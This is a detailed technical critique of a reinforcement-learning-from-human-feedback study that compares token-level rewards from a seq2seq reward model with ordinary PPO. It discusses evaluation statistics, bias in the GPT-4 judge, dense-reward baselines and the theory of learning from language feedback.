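With 1,000 comparisons, a win rate of 76.9% has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points and a 95% margin of roughly twice that. With the same number of comparisons, PPO-T's 67.9% on Reddit summaries would have a margin of about 3 points rather than 22.

The win rates may not all come from full test sets. The 83 wins and 11 losses behind the 0.88 for safety seem to come from about 100 comparisons. If the other win rates did too, the standard error at 76.9% would be 4.2 points. PPO-T would still be clearly ahead of PPO in all six columns, but its 60.5% against DPO would have a 95% confidence interval of about 51% to 70%, which barely excludes a tie. Ordinary PPO's safety win rates of 0.59 and 0.60 would be hard to distinguish from no improvement.

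None of these calculations covers variation between training runs. Two PPO runs with the same settings but different random seeds can produce noticeably different policies, and the paper describes repeated evaluations but no repeated training. The six columns provide a little evidence on this, because each involves separately trained models. If PPO-T and PPO were equally likely to win each column, independently of the others, PPO-T would win all six about 1.6% of the time. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation for the overall direction, but the size of the gain in any one column remains uncertain.

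### What GPT-4 was looking for

All the win rates come from GPT-4's judgements, and the paper reports no human judgements of the trained models. GPT-4 also labelled the DialogSum preference pairs, which makes it harder to know whether people would rate either policy's summaries as highly as GPT-4 did. This doesn't obviously favour PPO-T over PPO, since both reward models learned from the same labels.

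A subtler problem is that GPT-4 had different instructions for labelling the pairs and for judging the trained models. When it labelled the pairs, conciseness counted only if both summaries were correct and complete. When it judged the models, it had to pick the most concise and accurate summary, and to prefer the shorter of two that were about equally accurate. Zhou and colleagues rewrote the prompt for judging and treat the two versions as equivalent, but the second doesn't include completeness as a criterion.

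Two possible summaries of Ana and Ben's chat show how this could change the result. "Ana and Ben move dinner to Saturday" is accurate and short. "Ben has to work late on Friday, so he and Ana move dinner to Saturday" also gives the reason. The second could win under the labelling instructions because it captures more of the conversation, while the first could win under the judging instructions because it is equally accurate and shorter.

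PPO therefore learned from labels that put completeness first, but the judge that evaluated its summaries gave more weight to brevity. Some of the length that counted against it may have been a correct response to its training data. PPO-T learned from the same labels but produced short summaries, which could mean that it avoided a length bias or that it learned less of the preference for completeness. Judging the same summaries again with the original labelling prompt would help show which, without new training.

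The safety prompt combined harmlessness and safety information in one question, so the safety win rate doesn't measure harmlessness alone. PPO's 14-word reply about food poisoning is hard to misuse, but it contains no safety information and would probably lose to PPO-T's 89-word reply. Zhou and colleagues say that PPO fell short of the greatest safety improvement, but the win rates don't show that its answers were more harmful, because a policy that gave harmless but uninformative refusals would also have lost.

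The judge's preference for safety information happens to suit a reward assigned token by token. The preference is still reasonable, and a judge that rewarded bare refusals would have been worse. A fairer test would score harmfulness and helpfulness separately. The utility scores partly do this, and they support PPO-T, but they don't measure harm.

Language models used as judges can also favour whichever response comes first. A common remedy is to judge each pair twice, swapping the order, but the paper doesn't say whether the researchers did so.

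### Whether ordinary PPO was a fair opponent

PPO's results look weak for a widely used method. Its win rates over the starting models were 0.59 and 0.60 for safety, a net lead (wins minus losses) of at most about 20 points. In the Aligner experiments described earlier, ordinary RLHF gave Alpaca-7B a net lead of 62.6 points for harmlessness. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because the earlier run used Aligner's corrections as its chosen responses and a different judging procedure. Still, the earlier result suggests that ordinary RLHF can improve safety much more than it did here.

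The training settings may partly explain PPO's loss of utility. Zhou and colleagues took most of them from the Safe RLHF code base and set the number of PPO epochs to three. They don't describe tuning the settings for each method or a rule for choosing the best checkpoint. More training on a flawed reward can make a policy worse, so stopping PPO after one epoch might have preserved more of the model's utility.

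The scalar reward model also trained for three epochs. Developers often train such models for only one, because the models quickly start to memorise their preference pairs. Memorisation was a risk here, with only a few thousand prompts and about ten pairs for each. Three epochs are more usual for supervised fine-tuning, which is how the seq2seq reward model was trained.

#### Different distances from the starting model

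The appendix plots each policy's KL divergence from the starting model over one epoch. Ordinary PPO diverged quickly, while the runs with the seq2seq reward model stayed closer. The researchers take this as a sign that token rewards make more targeted changes. If they are right, PPO-T improved the responses more while changing the model less, which would be an advantage.

But it also means that the main comparison is between policies at different distances from their starting points. As a policy moves away, true quality tends to rise and then fall, so PPO may have passed its best point before the final evaluation. One could check this by saving each policy at several stages and comparing PPO with PPO-T at the same KL divergence. If PPO-T still won by a wide margin, over-optimisation couldn't explain the gap. If PPO did much better at a smaller distance, its weaker final result would be partly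 due to how long it trained.

Setting the KL coefficient to 0.02 for both methods doesn't solve this, because their rewards have different scales. A seq2seq total can reach 50 for a 50-token response, while the range of a scalar reward model's scores depends on its training. The same coefficient can therefore constrain one method much more than the other. A fair comparison would try several coefficients for each.

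The other two baselines had their own limits. DPO used a coefficient of 0.1, which plays the same role in its objective as the KL coefficient does in RLHF, so it had a stronger pull towards the starting model than a coefficient of 0.02 would have given. RFT picks the best of eight responses, and such a choice can move the distribution of responses only so far. Its KL divergence from the starting model is at most

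$$\ln 8 - \frac{7}{8} \approx 1.2$$

before the fine-tuning step, whatever reward model does the choosing. PPO and PPO-T had no fixed limit of this kind.

### Missing checks and replication

Zhou and colleagues conclude from the trained policies that the seq2seq reward model can accurately tell good responses from bad ones. The usual, more direct test is to measure a reward model's accuracy on preference pairs it hasn't seen. For the seq2seq reward model, this would mean adding up the token scores of each response and comparing the totals. The paper doesn't report this accuracy for either reward model.

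Measuring accuracy on held-out pairs would help locate the source of PPO-T's gains, though it wouldn't settle how well a reward model trains a policy, since an accurate model can still train one slowly. If the seq2seq totals ranked new pairs better than the scalar scores did, the reward model had learned the preference better. If they ranked them equally well or worse, the gains would have to come from the way the reward is delivered to the policy. Checking accuracy separately on pairs where annotators chose the shorter response could also show whether the totals favour longer ones.

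All the methods ran on the Safe RLHF code base, but the paper doesn't link to code for the seq2seq reward model itself, and a search found no public code for it. The search also found no independent replication and no test on a larger model, though *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference* cites the work. The researchers who developed the method name the small models and narrow range of tasks as a limitation, which they attribute to the cost of training and annotation.

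## Whether language or denser reward explains the gain

PPO-T's reward model learns by writing text, and its policy gets a reward at every token. Either change from ordinary PPO could account for the better models. PPO-S helps separate them because it uses the same seq2seq reward model but gives the policy one reward per response, as ordinary PPO does. On summaries, PPO-S keeps nearly all of the gain, so denser rewards explain little of it. On safety, only the token-by-token rewards kept the answers close to their original usefulness.

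### One number per response

The table gives win rates for PPO-S and for RFT-S, which uses the same totals to choose among sampled responses. The last row gives PPO-T's win rate against PPO minus PPO-S's, in percentage points.

| | Safety, Gemma-2B | Safety, Llama2-7B | DialogSum, Gemma-2B | DialogSum, Llama2-7B | TL;DR, Gemma-2B | TL;DR, Llama2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-S against PPO | 74.1% | 71.6% | 78.7% | 76.9% | 66.8% | 72.9% |
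| RFT-S against RFT | 55.9% | 55.8% | 78.2% | 80.1% | 68.9% | 66.7% |
| Extra lead of PPO-T | 13.6 | 4.0 | 1.8 | 0.5 | 1.1 | -0.8 |

On average, PPO-S beat PPO 73.5% of the time and PPO-T beat it 76.9% of the time. Most of that difference comes from the Gemma-2B safety column. On the four summary columns the two variants are within two points of each other, and PPO-S is ahead in one. Even if every win rate comes from a full test set, the gap between two of them has a standard error of about two to three points, so the summary gaps could be noise. Zhou and colleagues claim a "significant outperformance" of PPO-T over PPO-S, but they report no direct comparison between the two, and only the Gemma-2B safety column clearly supports the claim.

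The summary lengths support the same conclusion, since keeping them steady didn't require a reward at every token. PPO-S left dialogue summaries 1.99 units shorter than the starting model's for Gemma-2B and 2.48 units shorter for Llama2-7B, while ordinary PPO made them longer.

The safety win rates for PPO-S are less reliable. GPT-4 preferred PPO-S to the starting model 71% of the time for Gemma-2B and 64% for Llama2-7B, and preferred PPO to it 59% and 60% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, PPO-S should therefore beat PPO about 63% of the time for Gemma-2B and 54% for Llama2-7B. In the direct comparisons, it won 74.1% and 71.6% of the time. GPT-4's preferences don't have to follow Bradley-Terry exactly, but the 17-point gap for Llama2-7B makes it hard to say how much safer or more informative PPO-S was.

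### Refusals need the token rewards

PPO-S did much worse than PPO-T on utility, scoring -9.16 with Gemma-2B and -8.22 with Llama2-7B. It avoided about 7% of PPO's utility loss with Gemma-2B and 42% with Llama2-7B, while PPO-T avoided 89% and 86%.

PPO-S didn't collapse in quite the way PPO did. Its answers still varied in usefulness, with standard deviations of 2.83 and 2.92 in their utility scores, and its MT-Bench scores of 5.45 and 5.49 were almost the same as PPO-T's. Zhou and colleagues describe its answers as brief rather than outright refusals.

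This is the paper's best evidence for the denser-reward explanation, because PPO-S and PPO-T have the same best policy and differ only in how close training gets to it. The nine-word reply from PPO-S about food poisoning could earn at most about nine points. One example is weak evidence, but it is consistent with PPO-S not having reached the policy that maximises its own reward.

PPO's arithmetic suggests why. Implementations usually compute advantages with a decay factor $\lambda$, often 0.95. A reward that arrives $k$ tokens after a word then has a direct weight of only $\lambda^k$ in that word's advantage, and the critic's estimates have to make up the rest. At a distance of 50 tokens the weight is

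$$0.95^{50} \approx 0.08$$

PPO-S gives the total reward at the end, so the training signal for the opening words of a long answer depends almost entirely on the critic. PPO-T rewards those words immediately. Zhou and colleagues don't report their value of $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 1$, this effect would disappear, though the noise in the final reward would remain.

### Choosing among eight responses

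RFT-S and RFT don't use reinforcement learning, so the policy is never trained on token rewards. The comparison depends only on which of the eight sampled responses each reward model selects.

For summaries, RFT-S won 78% to 80% of the time on DialogSum and 67% to 69% on TL;DR. Those leads are about as large as PPO-T's over PPO. Selecting summaries by their seq2seq totals therefore gives better results, as judged by GPT-4, than selecting them by scalar scores, and that alone could produce most of the gain on these two tasks.

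On safety, RFT-S won only about 56% of the time. The two reward models may rank the starting model's answers about equally well, or eight samples may offer too little choice. Either way, better ranking of those answers can't explain PPO-T's large safety lead. The scalar reward seems to cause harm mainly once PPO pushes the policy away from them.

### The scoring rule could limit length by itself

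The scoring rule is a third possible explanation for the gain, besides language and denser reward. The way it turns matches and mismatches into points may limit response length regardless of what the reward model has learned about preferences.

Suppose each token has the same chance $q$ of being a mismatch, independently of the others. A response of $n$ tokens gains another token. The new token scores +1 only if it and every token before it match, and it scores -1 whenever it is a mismatch. Its expected score is

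$$(1-q)^{n+1} - q$$

This starts out positive and falls as the response gets longer. Once it turns negative, every further token lowers the expected total. The best length is therefore roughly

$$n^* = \frac{\ln q}{\ln(1-q)}$$

which is about 21 tokens if 10% of tokens are mismatches, 58 if 5% are, and 193 if 2% are. Nothing in this calculation involves a preference for short answers. A scalar score has no such built-in limit, so a small tilt towards length can keep pushing.

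The same effect could help RFT-S. Among summaries that depart from the reward model's wording early, the one with the fewest later mismatches gets the highest total, and shorter summaries have fewer places for mismatches to occur. GPT-4's instructions for judging dialogue summaries favoured concise ones, so a selection rule that happened to favour brevity would appear better at identifying good summaries.

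Zhou and colleagues take the steady lengths under PPO-S as evidence that learning in "the language space" gives more accurate feedback. Their comparison doesn't separate this explanation from the effect of the rule. One could test this by training a seq2seq reward model on pairs with shuffled labels and applying the same rule. If the summaries still kept their length, the rule would explain it.

But the rule is unlikely to explain the whole gain. On dialogue summaries, PPO-S beat the starting models 80% and 78% of the time, and its summaries were only 1% to 2% shorter. The policy must also have learned something about content from the seq2seq reward model.

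### The missing run

Two ways of training the reward model and two ways of delivering the reward give four combinations, and the experiments cover three.

| Reward model | One reward per response | Reward at every token |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar | PPO | Not tested |
| Seq2seq | PPO-S | PPO-T |

A scalar-trained reward model with equally dense rewards remains untested. If a policy trained with it preserved utility on the safety task, denser rewards would explain most of the gain there. If the policy collapsed into refusals as it did with PPO, denser rewards would help only when the reward model had learned from text.

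Methods for building a dense-reward control already existed. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) proposed one, and Chan, Sun and colleagues published their code for it. Zhou and colleagues cite this work but object that it still relies on a Bradley-Terry model's accuracy over whole responses. Ordinary PPO, which they did test, also relies on this, and that similarity would have made the dense-reward run a useful control.

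### Dense rewards from a scalar model

Chan and colleagues use the reward model's attention weights. When a transformer computes its score, its last layer assigns each token a weight that determines how much that token's representation contributes. Averaged over the layer's attention heads and rescaled to sum to 1 over the response, these weights $\alpha_t$ divide up the score:

$$R_t = \alpha_t\, r(x,y)$$

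The reward model already computes the weights, so the method adds almost no computation. It also leaves the best policy unchanged, because the token rewards add up to the original score and every complete response receives the same total reward as before. The paper's own proof is less direct and uses potential-based shaping, an older result about adding intermediate rewards.

Attention weights are never negative, which is a serious limitation. Suppose Ana and Ben's summary with the wrong day scores 0.2, and the reward model puts 30% of its attention on "Sunday" because that word lowered the score. "Sunday" then receives 0.06, the largest reward in the sentence. The critic can still learn that better summaries receive more reward, but the reward for "Sunday" encourages the error. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that good and bad parts of a response get rewards with the same sign.

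The experiments compared the method with ordinary RLHF and with a uniform version, which divides the score evenly among tokens and so adds no information about which ones matter. The table shows the average reward during training.

| Task | Ordinary RLHF | Uniform | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews (GPT-2) | 7.21 | 6.60 | 8.32 |
| Reddit summaries (GPT-J, 6B) | 9.03 | 9.03 | 9.18 |
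| Dialogue (OpenLLaMA, 7B) | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 |

Denser reward made almost no difference on Reddit summaries, where PPO-T and PPO-S also performed about the same. It helped a good deal in dialogue, where the uniform version got about 86% of the improvement, so most of the benefit came from spreading the reward out and only a little from choosing where to put it. On film reviews, the uniform version did worse than ordinary RLHF overall, but when the researchers forced the reviews to be longer, ordinary RLHF became unstable while all the dense versions stayed stable. They didn't search widely for better settings, so a well-tuned sparse run might have stayed stable too.

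In a separate test with an automatic judge, the dialogue model trained on attention-based rewards beat the one trained by ordinary RLHF 69.3% of the time. So changing only how a scalar reward is delivered can produce a lead close to PPO-T's on Reddit summaries. The task and judge differ, but we still can't assume that the missing run would have performed like ordinary PPO.

#### Rewards that can be negative

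*SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides the score among pieces of the response, which can be tokens, phrases or sentences. It uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing a payoff among players. Each piece receives its average contribution to the score over every order in which the pieces could be added.

Take the summary in two parts, "Ben has to work late on Friday" and "so he and Ana move dinner to Sunday". Suppose the reward model gives the first part 0.6 by itself, the second part -0.5 and the whole summary 0.2, and count an empty response as 0. The parts receive

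$$\tfrac12\big[(0.6-0) + (0.2+0.5)\big] = 0.65, \qquad \tfrac12\big[(-0.5-0) + (0.2-0.6)\big] = -0.45$$

The two rewards still sum to 0.2, but the half with the wrong day now gets a penalty. The method needs no text beyond the response itself.

An exact calculation has to score every combination of pieces, and 15 single words have 32,768 combinations. Cao and colleagues therefore group words into phrases or sentences and use an approximation. They report faster learning and higher final rewards than ordinary RLHF and attention-based rewards on sentiment control, summarisation and instruction following. A weakness is that the reward model has to score responses with parts blanked out, which are unlike anything in its training data.

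Another method gets dense rewards from DPO. The earlier formula for the best policy under a KL penalty can be turned around to give the reward in terms of the policy, and since a response's probability is a product over tokens, the reward becomes a sum over tokens:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \sum_t \log\frac{\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} + c(x)$$

Here $c(x)$ depends only on the prompt, and each term in the sum can serve as a token's reward. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and DPO lowered the probability of "Sunday" from 0.5 to 0.1, the reward for "Sunday" is about -0.16. If "shift" had a probability of 0.45 both before and after, its reward is 0, rather than the -1 it got from the seq2seq rule.

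According to *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference*, Rafailov and colleagues and Zhong and colleagues derived token rewards from DPO in 2024. Zhou and colleagues doubt that DPO makes a good reward model, because it trains on a fixed set of responses and works poorly when the pairs vary too little. But their seq2seq reward model also learns from a fixed set of pairs, and PPO can apply either model to new responses. A run with DPO's token rewards would have been another useful control.

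The nearest published experiment to the missing run is probably *RED* (2024), which spreads the feedback on a whole response across its tokens. It uses the Safe RLHF benchmark and trains LLaMA-7B, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. *RED* reports consistent improvements over sparse rewards in question answering, summarisation and making models less harmful and more helpful. But its evaluation includes the reward scores themselves, and a higher score shows only that training optimised the reward more effectively, which might make things worse for a policy at risk of refusing everything.

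### How much density adds elsewhere

A cleaner test keeps the reward model's training data fixed and changes only whether rewards are given per response or per token. *Aligning Large Language Models via Fine-grained Supervision* did nearly this with LLaMA-7B. Claude 2 made small edits to rejected responses, and the researchers trained reward models to prefer the edited versions. Against a common reference model, ordinary PPO had a win rate of 46.5%. Training on the edits raised it to 51.2% with one reward per response and 51.6% with token rewards. Each figure has a margin of 1.8 points.

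Almost all of the gain therefore came from the edits, and the further 0.4 points could easily be chance. This resembles the summary results for PPO-S, but the edits gave the reward model new information from a stronger language model. Zhou and colleagues' reward model had only the original pairs. The baseline figure also came from an earlier project rather than a fresh run, and Claude judged the responses as well as supplying the edits. (PPO converged in half the time with the new method, but that comparison changed the data and the delivery together.)

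The work on sentence-level rewards found a somewhat larger effect. It trained Llama3.2-3B twice with the same reward model, giving a reward after each sentence in one run and the combined score at the end in the other. The policy rewarded after each sentence won 55.8% of comparisons, or 53.4% after an adjustment for length. With 805 prompts, the unadjusted lead is probably real but small.

The sentence-level method won 58.5% of the time against an ordinary response-level reward model, or 51.4% after adjusting for length. Much of its lead seems to have come from longer answers. The judge in that comparison may have favored length, while GPT-4's instructions in Zhou and colleagues' summary tests penalized it, so the same training method could look better or worse depending on the judge.

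The sentence-level work's most useful result for the missing run comes from a baseline that did poorly. This baseline used an ordinary reward model to score the response up to the end of each sentence, and took the change in score as that sentence's reward. The sentence-level method beat it 76.5% of the time, far more often than it beat the same kind of reward model with a single score. The paper attributes the baseline's poor performance to errors in scoring incomplete responses. A fair control for PPO-T would have to avoid this problem, for example by dividing up the final score, or dense rewards would look worse than they are.

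*Token-Level Credit Assignment Optimization for Generative Document Retrieval* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) more cleanly separates the effect of how the reward is delivered from the effect of the optimiser. The study trained a model to answer a search query by writing the right document's identifier one token at a time. The token reward measures how closely the model's internal state at each position resembles that of a frozen copy writing the correct identifier. Every token also receives a bonus if the identifier matches exactly.

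Token rewards were compared with a sequence-level reward, using GRPO for both. The measure was R@1, the percentage of queries whose top result is the right document. On MS MARCO, a collection of web searches, R@1 was 39.10 with the sequence-level reward and 39.60 with token rewards. On Natural Questions, it was 48.80 and 50.02. Before reinforcement learning the scores were 38.11 and 42.26, so switching to token rewards accounted for about a third of the total gain on MS MARCO and a sixth on Natural Questions.

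Denser rewards helped here too, but they again accounted for the smaller part of the gain. This setting favors token rewards because each training query comes with a correct identifier to compare against, whereas a summary has no single correct wording. The token rewards in Zhao and colleagues also contain information about the correct identifier that a success signal alone lacks.

### Process and outcome supervision

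Research on reasoning has a similar debate. Outcome supervision scores only the final answer, while process supervision scores each step. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) describes an experiment in which Lightman and colleagues trained a verifier on human labels for every step of maths solutions. Process supervision improved performance by about 8% over outcome supervision. But the step labels added new human judgements, which spreading out an existing score does not do.

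In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove that learning from feedback on outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from feedback on individual steps, up to factors polynomial in the number of steps. The proof assumes that the training data cover the relevant behaviour well enough. They conclude that any gap between the two in practice probably comes from the algorithms.

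That agrees with the comparison between PPO-S and PPO-T, which reached different policies in training even though their rewards favour the same one. A difference that is polynomial in the answer's length can still be important. For a 150-token answer, a factor equal to the length would mean 150 times as much data, and a factor equal to its square would mean 22,500 times as much.

Jia and colleagues also prove that, given a verifier or the ability to continue from any partial answer, the advantage function of any policy can serve as an optimal process reward, so a step's reward can be the change it makes to the expected final score. Suppose a policy finishes the summary 100 times from "move dinner to", and a scalar reward model gives these completions an average score of 0.9. If 100 completions from "move dinner to Sunday" average 0.2, "Sunday" gets a reward of -0.7, which locates the error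 without a rewrite. Doing this after each word of a 15-word summary takes 1,500 extra completions, while the seq2seq reward model can score all 15 words in one forward pass.

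## How much more a correction can teach than a score

The experiments leave it unclear how much of PPO-T's gain comes from language. Another approach is to work out theoretically how many attempts a learner needs when it receives text instead of a score. Xu, Nie and colleagues (2026) do this in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* for an agent that makes repeated attempts at one problem, and prove that it can learn exponentially faster from informative feedback than from a reward. A policy trained with a seq2seq reward model gets less of that advantage because the scoring rule discards most of the text.

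### Learning without seeing the reward

In each round, the agent picks an action from a finite set and receives text feedback. The action also earns a reward between 0 and 1, which the agent never sees. For Ana and Ben's chat, an action would be a whole summary, and the feedback might be "You have the wrong day." Xu and colleagues measure performance by regret, the total reward the agent misses by not choosing the best action every time.

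To learn anything about the reward, the agent has to connect it to the text. It does this through hypotheses, which are descriptions of the problem detailed enough to determine how good each action is and what feedback it produces. One hypothesis might be that a good summary gives Ben's reason and puts dinner on Saturday. The theory makes three main assumptions:

- The agent can work out how good any action would be if a given hypothesis were true.
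- The agent has a hypothesis verifier, which checks a hypothesis against the feedback on an action. It returns a loss of zero if the two are consistent and a positive loss if they aren't.
- The feedback is unbiased, meaning that on average the true hypothesis has a loss at least as low as any other.

If the agent writes "Sunday" and reads "You have the wrong day," the verifier rules out every hypothesis in which Sunday is right, but it doesn't show which of the remaining hypotheses is true. Xu and colleagues compare the verifier to a unit test, which can expose a faulty program but can't prove that a program is correct.

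They give the example of a coin whose chance of landing heads is 0, 0.1 or 0.5. If the agent calls heads and the reply is "match", that rules out 0 but leaves 0.1 and 0.5. A reply adding that the coin seems to favour tails could also rule out 0.5, which "match" or "miss" alone can't do.

### Counting the actions that can still surprise

An untried action can still surprise the agent if two hypotheses fit all the feedback so far but predict different rewards for that action. The transfer eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence of actions in which each one can still surprise the agent after feedback on the earlier ones. If the dimension is small, a few pieces of feedback are enough to determine the reward of every action.

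Formally, an action $a$ can still surprise the agent after actions $a_1, \dots, a_n$ if there are two hypotheses, $\eta$ and $\eta'$, for which

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{O \sim f_{\eta'}(a_i)}\big[\ell(a_i, O, \eta)\big] - \ell^{\min}_{\eta'}(a_i)\Big) \le \epsilon^2 \quad\text{and}\quad |r_\eta(a) - r_{\eta'}(a)| > \epsilon$$

Here $f_{\eta'}(a_i)$ is the distribution of feedback on $a_i$ if $\eta'$ is true, $\ell$ is the verifier's loss, and $\ell^{\min}$ is the lowest average loss that any hypothesis can have on that feedback. The first condition means that $\eta$ fits the feedback from $\eta'$ almost as well as possible, so the agent can't tell the two hypotheses apart. The second means that the rewards they assign to $a$ differ by more than $\epsilon$.

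This extends the eluder dimension, which Russo and Van Roy introduced in 2013 for learners that see their rewards. The first condition now compares how well the two hypotheses fit the feedback, instead of the rewards they predict for the earlier actions.

### Four kinds of feedback

Xu and colleagues apply the measure to a hidden solution with $L$ steps and $S$ options for each step. The reward is 1 if every step is right and 0 otherwise. With 10 options and 5 steps, there are 100,000 possible solutions.

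| Feedback | Dimension grows as | With $S=10$, $L=5$ | Most attempts needed | Information in first reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | $S^L$ | 100,000 | 100,000 | 0.0002 bits |
| Position of the first mistake | $SL$ | 50 | 46 | 0.5 bits |
| Position and correct step | $L$ | 5 | 6 | 3.7 bits |
| The whole solution | constant | 1 | 2 | 16.6 bits |

The last two columns are calculations for a careful agent facing a random solution. They don't appear in the paper, but they help explain why the dimension drops.

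If the agent learns only that an attempt is wrong, it can rule out only that combination, so it may have to try all 100,000.

Now suppose the feedback is "The first mistake is at step 3." The agent then knows that steps 1 and 2 are right and that its option for step 3 is wrong, so it can keep the first two steps and try another option for the third. Instead of searching through 100,000 combinations, it searches through 10 options at each of five steps, with at most nine wrong attempts per step. In the proof, two attempts that first go wrong at the same step with the same option can't both be surprising, because the feedback on one shows that the other must fail.

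A correction such as "Step 3 should be 7" gives the agent the right option for that step, so it doesn't have to search for it. The agent therefore makes at most five wrong attempts, whether each step has 10 options or 10,000. When the feedback contains the whole solution, the agent only has to copy it.

(In the proofs for these last two cases, the printed loss is highest when a hypothesis agrees with the feedback, which is the reverse of what the definition requires. This looks like a typing error, and the argument works once the sign is fixed.)

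Most of the improvement in this example comes from locating the mistake, which reduces the dimension by a factor of 2,000. Adding the correction reduces it by another factor of 10. In general, the correction reduces the dimension by a factor of $S$, which can be very large for text. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a 15-token summary, $SL$ is 480,000 and $L$ is 15. But a fine-tuned language model gives most of those tokens almost no probability, so it has far fewer realistic options to try.

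#### Scores with partial credit

The drop from 100,000 to 50 depends on an all-or-nothing reward. A scalar reward model gives graded scores, which can be much more informative. If the score were the fraction of correct steps, an agent could change one step at a time and see whether the score rose, fell or stayed the same. It would need at most 42 attempts, slightly fewer than the 46 it may need when the feedback locates the first mistake.

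The exponential advantage is therefore over a bare pass or fail, and it doesn't imply that text beats a good graded score by nearly as much. This fits how well PPO-S did on summaries with only a total score. However, real scores are noisy, so an agent may need many attempts to tell that changing one word raised the score.

### When text is at least as good as a score

Xu and colleagues also prove a more general result. They call feedback discriminative if it can reveal any difference in reward. That is, for some constant $C_F$, every action $a$ and every alternative hypothesis $\eta'$,

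$$|r_\eta(a) - r_{\eta'}(a)|^2 \le C_F\, \mathbb{E}_{o \sim f_\eta(a)}\big[\ell(a, o, \eta') - \ell^{\min}_\eta(a)\big]$$

If a hypothesis predicts the wrong reward for an action, the verifier must find a mismatch between that hypothesis and the feedback on the action. For discriminative feedback, the transfer eluder dimension (with the loss scaled by $C_F$) is never larger than the ordinary eluder dimension for learning from rewards.

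The proof starts with two hypotheses that fit the same text feedback. By the inequality, they must predict nearly the same rewards for the actions tried so far, so an agent that saw only those rewards couldn't tell them apart either. Any action whose reward is still uncertain after text feedback would therefore also be uncertain after reward feedback alone. For example, a critique that includes a mark out of ten is at least as useful as the mark alone.

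The result doesn't cover all useful feedback. A comparison between two summaries shows which is better but not by how much, so Xu and colleagues class such comparisons as non-discriminative. They class an expert's action the same way, since one good summary doesn't show how bad the others are. The whole solution to the five-step puzzle does determine every reward, but only because there is a single right answer and everything else scores 0.

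A rewrite from a seq2seq reward model most closely resembles an expert's action. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that rewrites are at least as informative as scores, though they may be in practice.

### HELiX and the two games

The paper's algorithm, HELiX, keeps every hypothesis that fits the feedback well enough. If one action is best under all of them, the agent takes it. Otherwise, it picks the hypothesis that promises the highest reward and acts on that. After $T$ rounds, the regret grows no faster than about

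$$T^{3/4}\sqrt{\dim_{TE}}$$

apart from logarithmic factors and a term for the size of the hypothesis space. The average regret per round therefore shrinks towards zero. Because of the square root, reducing the dimension from 100,000 to 50 improves this bound by a factor of about 45, not 2,000.

Xu and colleagues tested a practical version of HELiX on Battleship and Minesweeper, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a limit of 20 turns. The model proposed three hypotheses with an action for each, then scored every action under every hypothesis. In both games, HELiX earned more reward than ordinary chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model reasons once and acts. It also did better than a version that didn't check for an action all the hypotheses agree on.

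HELiX used 3.7 to 4 times as many tokens as the baseline, so extra computation may explain part of its lead. Both methods also received the same text feedback, so the games test a way of using feedback and don't compare learning from text with learning from a score.

### What reaches the policy

Xu and colleagues don't discuss reward models that rewrite answers, so applying their example to one is an inference. A seq2seq reward model can write a full correction, but the scoring rule passes on only matches and mismatches, not the corrected words. The resulting feedback is closer to locating the mistake than to the full corrections near the bottom of the table, and it loses the factor of $S$.

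Li, Jiang and Li (2026), in *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback*, measured the effect of a similar omission. They treat a problem as a set of hidden requirements, such as a user wanting a film from the 1990s. In theory, if feedback only rules out a proposed requirement, the number of proposals to test grows with the number of candidates, $H$. If feedback can include a missing requirement, the number grows with $K/p$, where $K$ is the number of true requirements and $p$ is the chance of extracting one from the feedback.

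One test of this used a version of the code-breaking game Mastermind with three positions and up to 20 colours. With 60 candidates, the algorithm tested 50.8 proposals on average and solved 74% of games when the feedback showed only that a proposal was wrong. When the feedback could include a requirement, it tested 18.1 and solved 99%. The advantage was smaller than the theory might suggest, because the number of proposals tested with this richer feedback also rose, from 3.9 with nine candidates to 18.1 with 60.

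The scoring rule marks later mismatches as well as the first mistake. Xu and colleagues give a similar example with a hidden string of zeros and ones. If feedback marks each digit right or wrong, the dimension is 1, because a wrong 0 has to be a 1. With 10 options per step, marking one wrong still leaves nine, but the agent can try a new option at every unsolved step in the same attempt, so it needs at most 10 attempts instead of 46.

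The dimension in that 10-option case is 41, although a sensible agent never needs more than 10 attempts. This is because the dimension is based on the longest sequence of actions that could each be surprising, even if that sequence wastefully changes only one step at a time. So the dimension isn't a lower bound on difficulty. Xu and colleagues give a more extreme case, in which the feedback identifies the best action but gives no information about the other rewards. The dimension there is infinite, yet the agent can solve the problem after a single reply.

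#### Where the comparison breaks down

The puzzle has only one right solution, so "The first mistake is at step 3" is a fact. But Ana and Ben's chat can be summarized well in many ways, so a mismatch between two summaries may be only a difference in wording.

PPO also learns differently from the agent in the theory. Xu and colleagues study in-context learning, in which an agent uses earlier feedback to choose its next action without changing the model's weights. That agent can discard a hypothesis for good after one contradiction, whereas a penalty on "Sunday" in PPO only makes the word somewhat less likely. An appendix extends the theory to problems that change from round to round, as prompts do in RLHF, but it doesn't cover weight updates. The speed-ups in the table therefore indicate what the feedback contains, but they can't predict how fast PPO will learn from it. Even so, Critique-GRPO,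 a method for training on critiques, draws on this theory.

### When the feedback is wrong

The theory also assumes unbiased feedback. The verifier can make random mistakes, as long as the true hypothesis still fits best on average. A learned reward model can easily violate this assumption. If it picked up a length bias from GPT-4's labels, its rewrites would consistently favour the hypothesis that people want longer summaries.

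Xu and colleagues analyze the case where the true hypothesis's average loss can exceed the minimum by up to $\Delta$. The regret bound then gains a term that grows linearly with the number of rounds, at a rate proportional to $\sqrt{\Delta}$, so more feedback no longer brings the guaranteed average regret to zero. Because of the square root, making $\Delta$ 100 times smaller reduces this term only tenfold.

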